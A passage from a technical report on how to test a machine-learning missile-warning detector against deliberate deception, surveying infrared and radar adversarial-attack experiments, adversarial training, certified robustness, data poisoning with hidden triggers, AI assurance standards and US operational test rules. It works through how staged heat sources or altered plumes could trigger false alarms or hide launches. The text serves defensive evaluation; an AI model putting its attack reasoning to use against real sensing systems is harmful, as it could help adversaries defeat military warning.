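Changing 10,000 pixels one by one requires access to the data, either on the link or in the ground station. Good authentication blocks most such changes, and the claim for the example detector assumes that the opponent has no such access. An opponent outside the system can only change the scene or the signal, and the change has to survive the path to the classifier. The atmosphere absorbs and scatters heat radiation, optics blur fine patterns, and the satellite observes the scene again every few seconds.

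Researchers represent these difficulties by searching for one physical object *p* that works well on average over many conditions *t*:

p* = the *p* that maximises E[L(f(t(x, p)), y)]

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched in this way for patches to wear on clothing, varying the scale and position, adding sensor noise, and bending the simulated patches like wrinkled fabric. The results of such a search are only as reliable as the simulated conditions are realistic. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) therefore tested printed patches in real aerial pictures. It notes that aerial and satellite images are taken through long stretches of air, with haze and changing light, and calls physical attacks under these conditions "relatively underexplored".

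Physical attacks are usually harder to carry out than digital ones, but a staged heat source can brighten a few pixels far more than a 3 percent limit on pixel changes would allow. A supplier who has tested only small pixel changes may have left out the attack an opponent is most likely to try.

### Four recent experiments

The strongest recent experiments on infrared and radar software concern people, road traffic and military vehicles.

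Zhao and colleagues attacked detectors of people and vehicles in infrared road scenes. On a collection of 4,200 images with six kinds of object, a widely used network called YOLO-v8 scored 81.6 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that reflects both missed and false detections. Its score fell to 12.1 under a digital attack by someone with full knowledge of the network.

Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, made a patch of heat-blocking material using full knowledge of an older network, YOLOv3. A person carried it towards an infrared camera, from 45 metres away to 15. With the detection threshold at 0.5, the patch hid the person every time at 35 to 45 metres, 88 percent of the time at 25 to 35 metres, and 31 percent of the time at 15 to 25 metres. With the threshold at 0.1, it hid the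 person at most 11 percent of the time in any of these ranges.

Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see only the detector's confidence scores. They looked for a single pattern of cold patches that would hide any wearer in any pose. In outdoor trials at 4.8 to 8.4 metres, the pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 93 percent of cases. In digital tests of nine networks on the same images, success ranged from 20 to 90 percent depending on the network.

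The radar experiment used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated placing four small reflectors on or near each vehicle. The attacker knew the network but not the radar's viewing angle. The best arrangements made the network misidentify 69.1 percent of the images it previously identified correctly, compared with 7.4 percent for random arrangements. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated such an attack in flight.

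| Experiment | Task | Attacker's knowledge | Before the attack | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, digital | Find objects in infrared road scenes | Full | Average precision 81.6 | Average precision 12.1 |
| Yong and colleagues, physical | Find a person in infrared | Full | Consistently found a person without the patch | Missed 31 to 100 percent at threshold 0.5, 4 to 11 percent at 0.1 |
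| Hu and colleagues, physical | Find a person in infrared | Confidence scores only | Average precision 90.7 on test images | Missed 93 percent at threshold 0.5 |
| Lemeire and colleagues, simulated | Identify vehicles by radar | Network, but not viewing angle | 0.4 percent wrong | 69.1 percent of correct answers became wrong |

The figures in the last two columns can't be compared across rows, because average precision isn't an error rate and each team chose its own images.

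### How far the results carry to satellite warning

Infrared small-target detection is the research field closest to satellite warning. Its targets often cover fewer than 20 pixels, according to *Robust infrared small target detection using self-supervised and a contrario paradigms* (2024). Hu and colleagues, by contrast, excluded people less than 120 pixels tall.

There appears to be no comparably strong attack experiment from 2025 or 2026 on targets this small. *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used an adversarial method to make such detectors more robust, but recent tests mostly involve accidental degradation. *AVID* (2026), for example, simulates seven kinds of degradation, including noise, blur and camera shake, on aerial targets 8 to 16 pixels in size. It shows how fragile these targets are, since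 a blur or shift of a few pixels can affect much of one, but it does not search for the worst case. The survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) finds that research has concentrated on measuring detection performance.

A small target can help the defender by limiting how many pixels an opponent controls. If an opponent controls only 20 of the 10,000 pixels in the linear example, changing each by the full brightness range moves the score by at most 0.4, too little to make the detector classify the cloud as a missile. But a detector built for small targets would give much more weight to the few pixels in the middle of an event. If those weights were 0.2 instead of 0.02, changing the 20 pixels by slightly more than 15 percent of the range would be enough.

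Coarse pixels also rule out some attacks. The patch in Yong and colleagues' experiment works through its shape, but a satellite pixel that covers a kilometre of ground records only the total heat from everything inside it, so the shape of a small patch makes no difference. An opponent could still control how bright a source is in each infrared band, how its brightness changes and how it moves, so a realistic search would vary those properties. Timing may be especially important for detectors like the one in *Probing Deep into Temporal Profile Makes the Infrared Small Target Detector Much* (2025), which finds small targets from how each pixel's brightness changes over time.

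Requiring detections in several consecutive frames helps only if the attack sometimes fails during that sequence. Suppose a false source fools the classifier in 90 percent of frames, and an alarm requires 12 detections in a row. If success in each frame is independent, the source causes an alarm about 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²). If it exploits the same weakness in every frame and fails only in unsuitable weather, it causes an alarm about 90 percent of the time.

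These experiments also give no basis for predicting how distance would affect an attack on a satellite 36,000 kilometres away. Yong and colleagues' patch worked better from farther away, because the camera recorded less detail of the person, but Hu and colleagues' pattern worked worse. Its success rate fell from 100 percent at 6 metres to 85 percent at 8.4, because the wearer covered fewer pixels. The two patch experiments measured how often the detector missed a person, which gives no indication of how often an opponent could make a missile appear in an empty region.

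The experiments are good evidence that networks of this general kind can fail badly against an attacker who searches for their weaknesses. The experiments don't provide an error rate for missile warning, so the supplier has to measure one by attacking the actual detector.

### A procedure for the example detector

The testers should first define what the opponent may change. For a false alarm, the limits might cover the brightness, colour, duration and motion of a staged heat source. For a hidden launch, they might cover how far the opponent can alter a plume without spoiling the flight. The testers also need to state how many practice attempts the opponent gets and whether it sees the results. Intelligence analysts and missile engineers are better placed to set these limits than the people who built the classifier, who may be tempted to choose limits that the classifier can meet.

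Next, the testers attack the detector with full knowledge of the network, its training data, the threshold and every defence. The opponent described in the claim knows less, but a result obtained this way stays valid if a secret leaks. The testers must actively search for inputs that cause errors. In Lemeire and colleagues' simulation, a tester who tried only random arrangements would have underestimated the error rate by a factor of nine.

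The testers also have to check the search for deceptive inputs. They can give it more steps, start it from several different points and widen the limits. The success rate should rise as the limits widen and approach 100 percent with no limits. If it doesn't, the search is faulty, and a low success rate is no evidence that the detector resists deception.

They then repeat the attack with less knowledge, developing it on a substitute classifier and trying it on the real one. The claim assumes an opponent who can train a similar classifier to practise on, so keeping the real one secret may protect it less than the supplier expects. Lemeire and colleagues developed reflector arrangements against one radar network and tried them on two others. The arrangements fooled AlexNet 76.9 percent of the time, more often than they had fooled the original network, but MobileNetV2 was much harder to fool.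 The opponent may also have to practise on scenes that differ from those in the real attack. Hu and colleagues developed a pattern on one collection of images, where it succeeded against YOLOv3 62 percent of the time. On four other collections, its success rate ranged from 34 to 77 percent.

If the developers add a defence, the testers have to search again with the defence included. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies patches that hide cars from aerial cameras, calls this a "defense-aware" attack and tests it separately from an attack that transfers from another network. If the developers of the example detector add a check that rejects any source that doesn't accelerate like a rocket, the new search should consider only sources that do.

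Finally, the testers should build some of the most successful attacks and record them with a real sensor, since the simulation may have left out something that affects how well they work.

The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Attack | Launches missed | Staged sources that cause an unconfirmed alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random variations | 0.6% | 1% |
| Full knowledge of the classifier, but unaware of the physical checks | 2% | 3% |
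| Developed on a substitute, aware of the physical checks | 4% | 9% |
| Full knowledge of the classifier and the checks | 12% | 25% |

A supplier who reported only the results for random variations could say that the detector meets its target of detecting 99 launches in 100. Against the opponent in the claim, who has a substitute and presumably knows how rockets accelerate, the detector misses 4 launches in 100 and so falls short of the target. Keeping the classifier secret reduces the miss rate by roughly 8 percentage points, from 12 to 4 percent.

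The testers should also report each figure separately for each type of missile and background, since an opponent could attack using only the type that the detector misses most often.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most common defence, and there is good evidence that it works against known attacks. Developers search for inputs that fool the network, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and repeat this as the network learns.

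In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one common form of defense raised YOLO-v8's score under attack from 12.1 to 57.2, but lowered its score on ordinary images from 81.6 to 65.8 and on blurred images from 57.3 to 41.0. The loss on blurred images would be a particular problem for a satellite, whose view of a distant plume is always somewhat blurred.

Their best version reduces these drawbacks by using the fact that certain kinds of object usually look hotter than others in infrared, even when the weather changes. The training gives more weight to images where the network's detections don't fit this order. This version scored 73.9 on ordinary images and 70.6 under the same attack. On blurred images it scored 52.4, still below the network with no adversarial training. Their main attacks took only 10 steps, so a longer search might have found inputs that lowered the score further. An older type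 of attack with 150 steps was no more effective against this version, which is mildly reassuring.

In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023), adversarial training cut one attack's success rate from 49 to 15 percent and raised the average number of tries the attacker needed from 473 to 902.

The main weakness is that the network learns to resist only the kinds of change developers search for. Training it on 3 percent changes to pixels gives little reason to expect it to resist a staged heat source. Developers of the example detector would have to train it on simulated heat sources and disguised plumes, and its resistance would then depend on how realistic those were.

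### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the detector's answer. Unlike testing, it covers every attack that stays within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The linear detector's score can't cross zero unless some pixel changes by at least the size of the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the cloud, that is 0.6 ÷ 200, or 0.003. The attack described earlier changed pixels by 0.005, so the certificate would not have covered it.

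Neural networks need a different method. The best known is randomised smoothing, in which the software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the winning one has a probability of at least *p* under the noise, then no change smaller than *R* can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. With σ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.23. A change of this size alters each pixel by only 0.2 percent of the brightness range if it is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, or by about 5 percent if it is spread evenly over 20.

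A staged heat source would brighten those pixels by far more than 5 percent, so the certificate wouldn't apply. Adding more noise increases *R*, but it can also hide a faint plume. There is some evidence that small-target detectors can tolerate noise. *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) tested detectors with added noise at σ = 0.1 and found that changing their final stage made them significantly more robust. Smoothing also requires the software to classify each frame hundreds or thousands of times, which takes up part of the 60 seconds that the claim allows. A certificate proves only that the answer stays the same, so it can be valid even when the detector has mistaken a cloud for a missile.

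The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, reported that techniques for certified robustness applied only to "rather restrictive cases", tended to reduce performance and often needed excessive computation. It also reported progress in defences that guarantee an image classifier's answer against any change within a small region.

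That guarantee can't be applied directly to missile warning. A missile appears in a satellite's picture as a change within a small region, so a detector whose answer could never be altered by such a change would never report a launch. A useful certificate would have to be about physical quantities, such as a proof that no source accelerating by less than a stated amount can cause an alarm. Developers can prove this fairly easily for a handwritten check outside the classifier, provided acceleration is measured accurately.

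### Consistency checks and sensor fusion

Developers can check whether a network's input makes sense instead of making the network itself more robust. Some checks are generic, such as blurring or compressing an image to remove an attacker's fine patterns. Yong and colleagues found that their attack resisted both, which is unsurprising because the patch was a large, smooth shape.

Checks designed for a particular attack do much better. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), existing defences failed against an attack on traffic sign recognition. A new check designed for that attack achieved an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, of up to 99 percent. But its designers knew which attack they had to detect, and an opponent who learned of the check could look for a different attack.

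Checks on a heat source's colour, duration and motion are more promising because they restrict what the opponent can build, whatever method the opponent uses. The opponent can still search for a source that fools the classifier, but that source must also behave like a rocket. Each added check probably makes the attack harder, and testers can measure this by comparing the best attack with and without the check.

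Comparing sensors can similarly help to expose an attack, because a patch that blocks heat will not necessarily change how an object looks in visible light or on radar. However, *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch that deceived visible and infrared vehicle detectors at the same time, in real scenes at distances of 10 to 100 metres. As with the attacks on self-driving cars, the sensors viewed the object from almost the same place, so this is weaker evidence about a satellite and a distant radar. Testers should still search for attacks that deceive both at once. *AVID* degrades the visible images alone, then the infrared images alone, then both. A deception test could follow the same pattern with the satellite and the radar.

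### How results mislead

The most common problem is testing a new defence only against old attacks. Developers know how these attacks work and may have trained on them, so a good result is weak evidence that the defence will stop new ones. The evaluator should ask how old each attack is and whether anyone adapted it to the defence.

Some defences make adversarial inputs harder to find without removing them. If rounding or random processing hides how the detector's score responds to small changes in the input, a search that depends on those responses stalls, and its success rate is low. Testers can detect this problem by developing attacks on a substitute model and trying them on the detector. If these attacks succeed more often than one designed with full knowledge of the detector, the full-knowledge attack was not working properly.

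An attack's measured success can depend heavily on the detection threshold. When Yong and colleagues reproduced an earlier attack, it hid people about 95 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10 percent of the time at 0.6. The higher threshold made the attack look stronger than it was. A supplier could similarly make a detector look better by testing hidden launches at a low threshold and false alarms at a high one. Both tests should use the threshold that the detector will use in service.

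The choice of test scenes matters just as much. Yong and colleagues' digital tests used the roughly 120 pedestrians that the detector identified most confidently, which made them harder to hide. Testing a missile detector only on bright launches under clear skies would likewise make it look more robust than it is. Testers also need scenes with no missile, as *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* recommends for small-target detectors generally, because a detector that reports everything would never miss a launch. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add that overall scores make errors harder to analyse. They also note that researchers mostly train and test on the same dataset, which makes it hard to know how a detector would perform elsewhere.

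Poisoned training data can defeat this testing, because an attacker may have trained the network to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual pattern of flashes. The National Academies call it "intractable" to test for every possible trigger. They recommend making poisoning difficult and monitoring the detector's performance while it operates.

### The National Academies study and later US programmes

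The National Academies reached three findings in 2023 about attacks on military AI:

- Existing research considered attacks that need unimpeded access to the AI model, which would probably be impractical against the protections on deployed Air Force systems.
- Benchmark datasets were inadequate for simulating operational attacks. Greater resistance often came with lower performance, nobody understood the trade-off well, and defences built for known attacks were not effective against new ones.
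- Nobody understood well how such attacks would affect people and AI working together.

The finding about access is only partly reassuring because, according to the study, attacks developed on accessible models may also work on inaccessible ones, and an adversary can manipulate the environment without touching the model. Later experiments support these qualifications, although Hu and colleagues' attacker still needed the detector's scores, which a missile warning system would not give to an opponent.

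The finding about trade-offs has partly held up. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2026 that better training can reduce the loss of performance on ordinary images. It eliminated the loss for a network called SSD, which scored 71.6 on ordinary images, against 71.3 with standard training. Some loss remained for YOLO-v8 and the two other networks tested on the same images. This evidence still comes from benchmark images.

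The study recommended that the Air Force fund research on this trade-off and develop defences against known and novel attacks. It also proposed that red teams, which play the opponent, study adversaries who rely on camouflage and concealment rather than breaking into a system. It further suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which would presumably stay out of everyday use, like a radar's wartime modes.

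US defence research has since moved from benchmark attacks towards testing fielded systems. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began before the study, produced free software for attacking learned systems and comparing defences. In 2025 DARPA sought teams for SABER, a programme to build a red team that can attack AI in battlefield systems under realistic conditions. The Pentagon has also issued a manual that requires adversarial testing of AI-enabled systems. DARPA didn't set up either programme specifically for missile warning, but a supplier could use GARD's tools for the digital part of the procedure. Simulating heat sources and plumes would still require the military's own data on missiles.

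## What assurance standards for AI add

Neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508 requires a supplier to attack its own detector. Regulators and standards committees are now writing documents specifically for machine learning, but as of December 2026, none of the main ones appears to require a test in which an opponent arranges the scene in front of the sensor. Several mention adversarial inputs but tend to treat them as a security matter, and the security standards may not cover a staged scene either.

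### NIST's names for the attacks

The documents describe attacks in different words. The closest thing to a common vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in March 2025. For software that classifies or predicts, it distinguishes three kinds of attack:

- **Evasion:** the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes what it receives in use.
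- **Poisoning:** the attacker interferes with the training data or the model before use.
- **Privacy attacks:** the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model.

NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between.

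In these terms, a staged heat source is evasion and a misleading missile test is poisoning. The taxonomy includes physical attacks, such as printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that made software misread road signs. But much of the research it summarises concerns small changes to digital images, so a supplier who reports "evasion testing" may have tested only that kind of change.

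Alina Oprea, one of the taxonomy's authors, called most of the attacks "fairly easy to mount" in a press release that Europe Diplomatic Magazine republished. The release also covers attacks on chatbots, which anyone can reach over the internet, so the remark shouldn't be applied to a satellite. AI 100-2 sets no requirements, so a supplier can use its terms but can't comply with it.

### The operational design domain

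Most of the AI standards rely on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a learned model is meant to work. For the example detector, the ODD might specify that the sun is at least 10 degrees from the satellite's line of sight, that the source's brightness is within a set range, that the source stays in view for at least 12 frames, and that the missile is one of the listed types.

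EASA's guidance also uses an "operational domain" for the whole system, of which the learned model is only a part. EASA makes both kinds of domain central but gives no further guidance on defining them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method.

The ODD tells developers which data to collect and tells testers which conditions to sample. It also gives meaning to a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model could do on new inputs than it did in testing. One simple version holds with probability 1 − δ:

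true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test cases. With δ set to 0.05, if the example detector misses 0.5 percent of 10,000 simulated launches, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. The true miss rate is therefore below about 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the simulated launches are a random sample of the ones the detector will face.

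An opponent has no reason to respect that condition or the limits of the ODD. A pilot can switch off a learned landing aid in fog, but a missile warning system has to keep operating when the sun is low. If the sun is too close to the sensor's line of sight for half an hour a day, the ODD excludes only about 2 percent of the time, but an opponent who knows this can launch during that half hour. A detailed ODD therefore helps an opponent, so the supplier should protect it as carefully as the classifier.

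The opponent can also stay inside the ODD. Suppose the ODD has ten conditions, each divided into ten bands. That makes ten billion combinations, and a million test scenes can cover at most 1 in 10,000 of them. Most of the rest may never occur naturally, so leaving them out hardly affects the bound. But an opponent could stage a heat source with ordinary brightness, duration and colour in a combination that no test included.

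Developers often add a monitor that flags inputs outside the ODD, which helps against crude fakes. As with the colour check, the software shouldn't discard flagged inputs, because an opponent could then hide a real launch by getting it flagged.

### EASA's concept paper and proposed rules

EASA's concept paper sets out what the agency expects of machine learning until formal rules exist. The agency published Issue 02 in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. The proposed issue also covers models that learn by trial and error, symbolic AI, and operations with no human present.

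The central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training process. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs, generalises and copes with disturbances well enough. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, this involves validating the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions, measuring how well it generalises, and showing "resilience to small input perturbations or noise".

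That last item comes close to an adversarial test, but a supplier could argue that adding random noise satisfies it, and random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate search. EASA's concept paper deals with attackers in separate objectives on information security, under which developers identify threats specific to machine learning and reduce the risk.

EASA's first proposed regulations on AI, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the public comment period closed in March 2026, EASA had not responded to the comments by September, and a second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation.

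In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". A supplier could answer that question fully without mentioning an opponent. Cyber threats appear under a separate heading, on monitoring after deployment.

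According to EASA's consultation page, the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. The Act is more explicit about deliberate attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned data and adversarial examples. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. In the Act, accidental errors and faults come under robustness, and deliberate manipulation comes under cybersecurity.

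A draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, would add detail on the cybersecurity part. Its scope includes "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". On a plain reading, that covers a staged heat source as well as an altered image file, which is broader than the definition in DO-326A. But the scope doesn't mention physical scenes, and the words "where appropriate" could let a supplier decide that they don't matter.

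None of this binds a missile warning programme, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency has published a risk analysis for military AI that treats attack and defence techniques separately from safety risks such as poor accuracy. It could help an evaluator draw up a list of attacks, but it isn't a standard for suppliers to meet.

### The SAE and EUROCAE draft

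SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing an aviation standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Committee members planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, puts information security, and therefore attackers, out of scope for the first issue of the standard. That issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The slides are based on the standard's seventh draft, and the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments, so details may have changed.

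In the slides, the committee also treats the hardware that supports a learned model, including sensors and data links, as "random hardware". Engineers would therefore assess a sensor by how often it breaks, and that rate wouldn't include cases where a working sensor is deceived. The slides also describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A classifier that handles natural scenes well but fails on a staged one fits neither description, and engineers who tested it only on natural scenes would class it as correct and qualified.

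The committee approved a subgroup on information security in July 2025. The subgroup's report is also due at the end of 2026, but its title mentions only an "assessment" of security concerns, so it may not contain requirements.

### Functional safety and road vehicles

In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469), a joint report on AI in safety functions. It describes the properties of AI systems, their risks and methods for dealing with those risks. It also covers resilience to adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs. As a technical report, however, it only provides information and sets no requirements for suppliers.

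Its successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. The third part, with examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. In its description, BSI, the British standards body, promises only "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. This suggests that the new series will explain the problem without prescribing an adversarial test, though the final text could go further.

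ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", meaning that a model's output isn't good enough even though nothing has broken. That category describes a deceived detector better than anything in DO-178C or IEC 61508. An evaluator could ask the supplier to treat each successful deception as an output insufficiency with a known trigger. But the scope doesn't mention deliberate triggers, and the car industry has a separate security standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

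### The answers compared

Some of these entries are based on a document's published scope or the law behind it, so an evaluator should check them against the full text before relying on them in a contract.

| Document | Names adversarial inputs? | Requires a test against them? | Includes a scene arranged by an opponent? | Leaves the matter to security? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Small changes to inputs, and threats specific to machine learning | Robustness tests, which may use only noise | Not specifically | Partly, through separate security objectives |
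| EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07 | The AI Act does | The Act requires measures "where appropriate", with no set test | The Act's wording could include one | Yes, under the Act |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Yes | Measures "where appropriate" | The wording could include one | It is a security standard |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | No, security is out of scope | No | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes | No | "Malicious inputs" could include one | No requirement either way |
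| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Security threats in general | None announced | Not specifically | Probably, since it has only general considerations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not in its scope | None in its scope | Covers wrong outputs, but doesn't mention an opponent | ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle security |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes | No | Yes | It is a security reference |

### What an approval would prove

A regulator's approval of a supplier's AI component doesn't by itself show that the component resists deception, because the regulator may have accepted it without anyone having tried to fool it. For example, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and the FAA agreed to a method for showing that it complies with existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company's initial submission covered the network's design, its ODD, its training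 data and its test performance. They don't mention attackers, which is reasonable for Level D software whose advice a pilot can ignore.

The example detector probably wouldn't reach that stage, because it would be Level A on DO-178C's scale and EASA will initially accept machine learning only at Level C or below. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE has the same limit for aircraft and an equivalent one for ground systems. The supplier could argue that the classifier is less critical because a radar has to confirm its alarms, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA doesn't lower the level just because a learned component is part of a larger system. The argument would also fail if one false scene could deceive both sensors.

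Suppose a military customer adopts the civil process anyway and the detector passes. An opponent then stages a heat source whose brightness, colour and duration are all within the operational design domain (ODD). The detector raises a false alarm, even though its training data are well documented, its generalisation bound holds for natural scenes, and it tolerates noise. The approval would be evidence that the detector resists this deception only if the robustness tests had included a search for such heat sources, and an evaluator can find that out only by reading the test reports.

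The approval file would still contain evidence that the older standards don't require. Records of where the training data came from would show how many of the recorded launches were the opponent's own tests, which is the first thing to check for poisoning. EASA's guidance also calls for explanations of how the model reaches its results and for recordings of its operation. The explanations could reveal that a classifier relies on brightness and ignores motion, and investigators could examine the recordings after a suspicious alarm. Because any change to the computing platform requires an impact analysis, the customer would find out when old adversarial test results might no longer apply.

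### Whether to leave deception to security specialists

There are good reasons to leave deliberate attacks out of an AI safety standard. Attack methods change much faster than committees can revise documents, and people who design neural networks don't usually know what a foreign missile programme can build. The best defence may also be outside the learned component, in a radar or in the duty officers' procedures. Two standards that both covered attacks could contradict each other. The SAE and EUROCAE committee is similarly trying to add rules for what is new about machine learning without changing the existing standards for whole systems.

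Some of the security specialists disagree. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), by a cybersecurity subcommittee with a chair from GE Aerospace and a vice chair from Boeing, called it "imperative" to include protections against attacks in the first issue of the new standard. It warned that regulators might otherwise be unable to approve AI, because nobody could show that the AI was secure. It also judged that DO-326A and its companion would not be enough for AI on aircraft, and found no equivalent security standard for ground software, where the example classifier runs. The committee writing the standard has since created its security subgroup but kept security out of the first issue.

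Even this group concentrated on other attacks. The paper lists poisoned data, deliberately introduced bias, theft of the model and "model bypassing", in which an attacker creates conditions that keep the model from running. The list omits inputs that fool a working model, although the paper refers readers to outside lists that include them. So making security specialists responsible for deception doesn't guarantee that they will think of a staged scene.

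The larger problem is that testing for deception may be no one's responsibility. If an AI standard leaves attacks to DO-326A or IEC 62443, those standards may not cover a staged heat source either. Each team could follow its own standard correctly, and the detector would still reach the customer without being tested for deception.

The work is also hard to divide between security and safety teams, because defending a classifier usually means changing it. Adversarial training, for example, can lower performance on ordinary images. That loss might mean missing real launches, so a security team can't accept it alone, and a safety team needs to know how likely the attack is to work before judging whether the loss is worthwhile.

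A sensible arrangement would have intelligence and security specialists assess what the opponent can do, while the AI standard would require developers to test against those capabilities and report the effect on ordinary performance. Until a standard does this, a military customer can put the same terms in the contract and name the organisation responsible for dealing with scenes and signals that originate outside the system.

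## Planning operational tests against realistic threats

The civil standards leave it unclear who should test a detector against deception, but US military law and Pentagon rules require an organisation separate from the developer to test a major system before full production. The test must take place under realistic combat conditions, which include an opponent. A test is threat-representative if its targets, signals and tactics match intelligence assessments of what the opponent has. Planners still have to decide which deceptions to try, how to reproduce them and how many times to try them.

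### What the law requires

Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code defines operational testing as a field test of equipment under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether it would be effective and suitable when typical military personnel use it. Developmental testing checks whether the equipment meets its specification. Section 4171 bars a major programme from moving beyond low-rate production until its initial operational testing is complete. An assessment based entirely on computer models or design documents doesn't count as operational testing.

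Each armed service has a test agency that writes the plan and runs the test, but for major programmes DOT&E must first approve the plan in writing. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoDI 5000.98, 2024) sets the detailed rules. Testers must use the version of the system intended for service, operators trained to use it, and the other systems it depends on. The supplier's staff may take part only in the roles they would have in real operations. A test of the example detector would therefore need the satellite data, the radar, the links and real duty officers, and the supplier's engineers could adjust the threshold during the test only if that would be their job in service.

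DOT&E rarely rejects a test plan. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it approved 87 individual test plans that year and rejected one, because the programme lacked the resources to check its simulations. In December 2024 it also rejected the master test plan for missile defense because it included too few resources for future flight tests.

At the end of September 2025, DOT&E was overseeing 173 systems. It chooses them because of their cost, because of congressional or Pentagon interest, or because they provide a critical capability or a militarily significant change to one. A learned classifier might be a cheap software update to an existing ground system, so its place on the oversight list could depend on whether someone judges the change significant. The evaluator should check early whether the classifier is on the list.

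### Threats drawn from current intelligence

DoDM 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), covers how a system holds up under attack. It requires testers to use the latest intelligence and to consider physical attacks, cyberattacks, attacks through the electromagnetic spectrum, and chemical, biological and nuclear effects. It also lists "AI-based threats". For the example detector, the work would go roughly like this:

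1. A group of testers, users and threat specialists works out which functions the mission depends on and how an opponent could attack them. If they lack details of a particular threat, they should consider the family it belongs to.
2. Intelligence analysts describe the threats and help set criteria for accepting a surrogate, meaning a stand-in for the opponent's equipment.
3. In cooperative tests, testers look for weaknesses under conditions they have agreed with the system's owner.
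4. The developers correct what they can, and the testers check the corrections.
5. In adversarial tests, a team plays the opponent while a trained unit carries out its normal mission. The team has to represent the adversary's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action".
6. The group updates its assessment at each major decision, and again in service if the threat or the system changes.

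The fifth step comes closest to requiring tests for deception. It clearly covers a forged radar echo, because the test plan has to describe the adversary's means of electronic attack, the physical paths it could take and the radar's protection against it. Whether it covers a staged heat source is less certain. Infrared light is part of the electromagnetic spectrum, but the detailed guidance mostly concerns radio equipment, with instructions about antennas, transmit power and the ratio of jamming to signal. A planner who follows the guidance item by item could leave out the staged heat source, so the evaluator should look for it by name in the first step.

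In practice, operational tests also tend to focus on intruders. DOT&E reports that cyberattacks remain the most common non-physical threat in these tests, ahead of attacks through the electromagnetic spectrum. It often approves test plans on the condition that testers cover more of the non-physical threats.

### Extra rules for learned software

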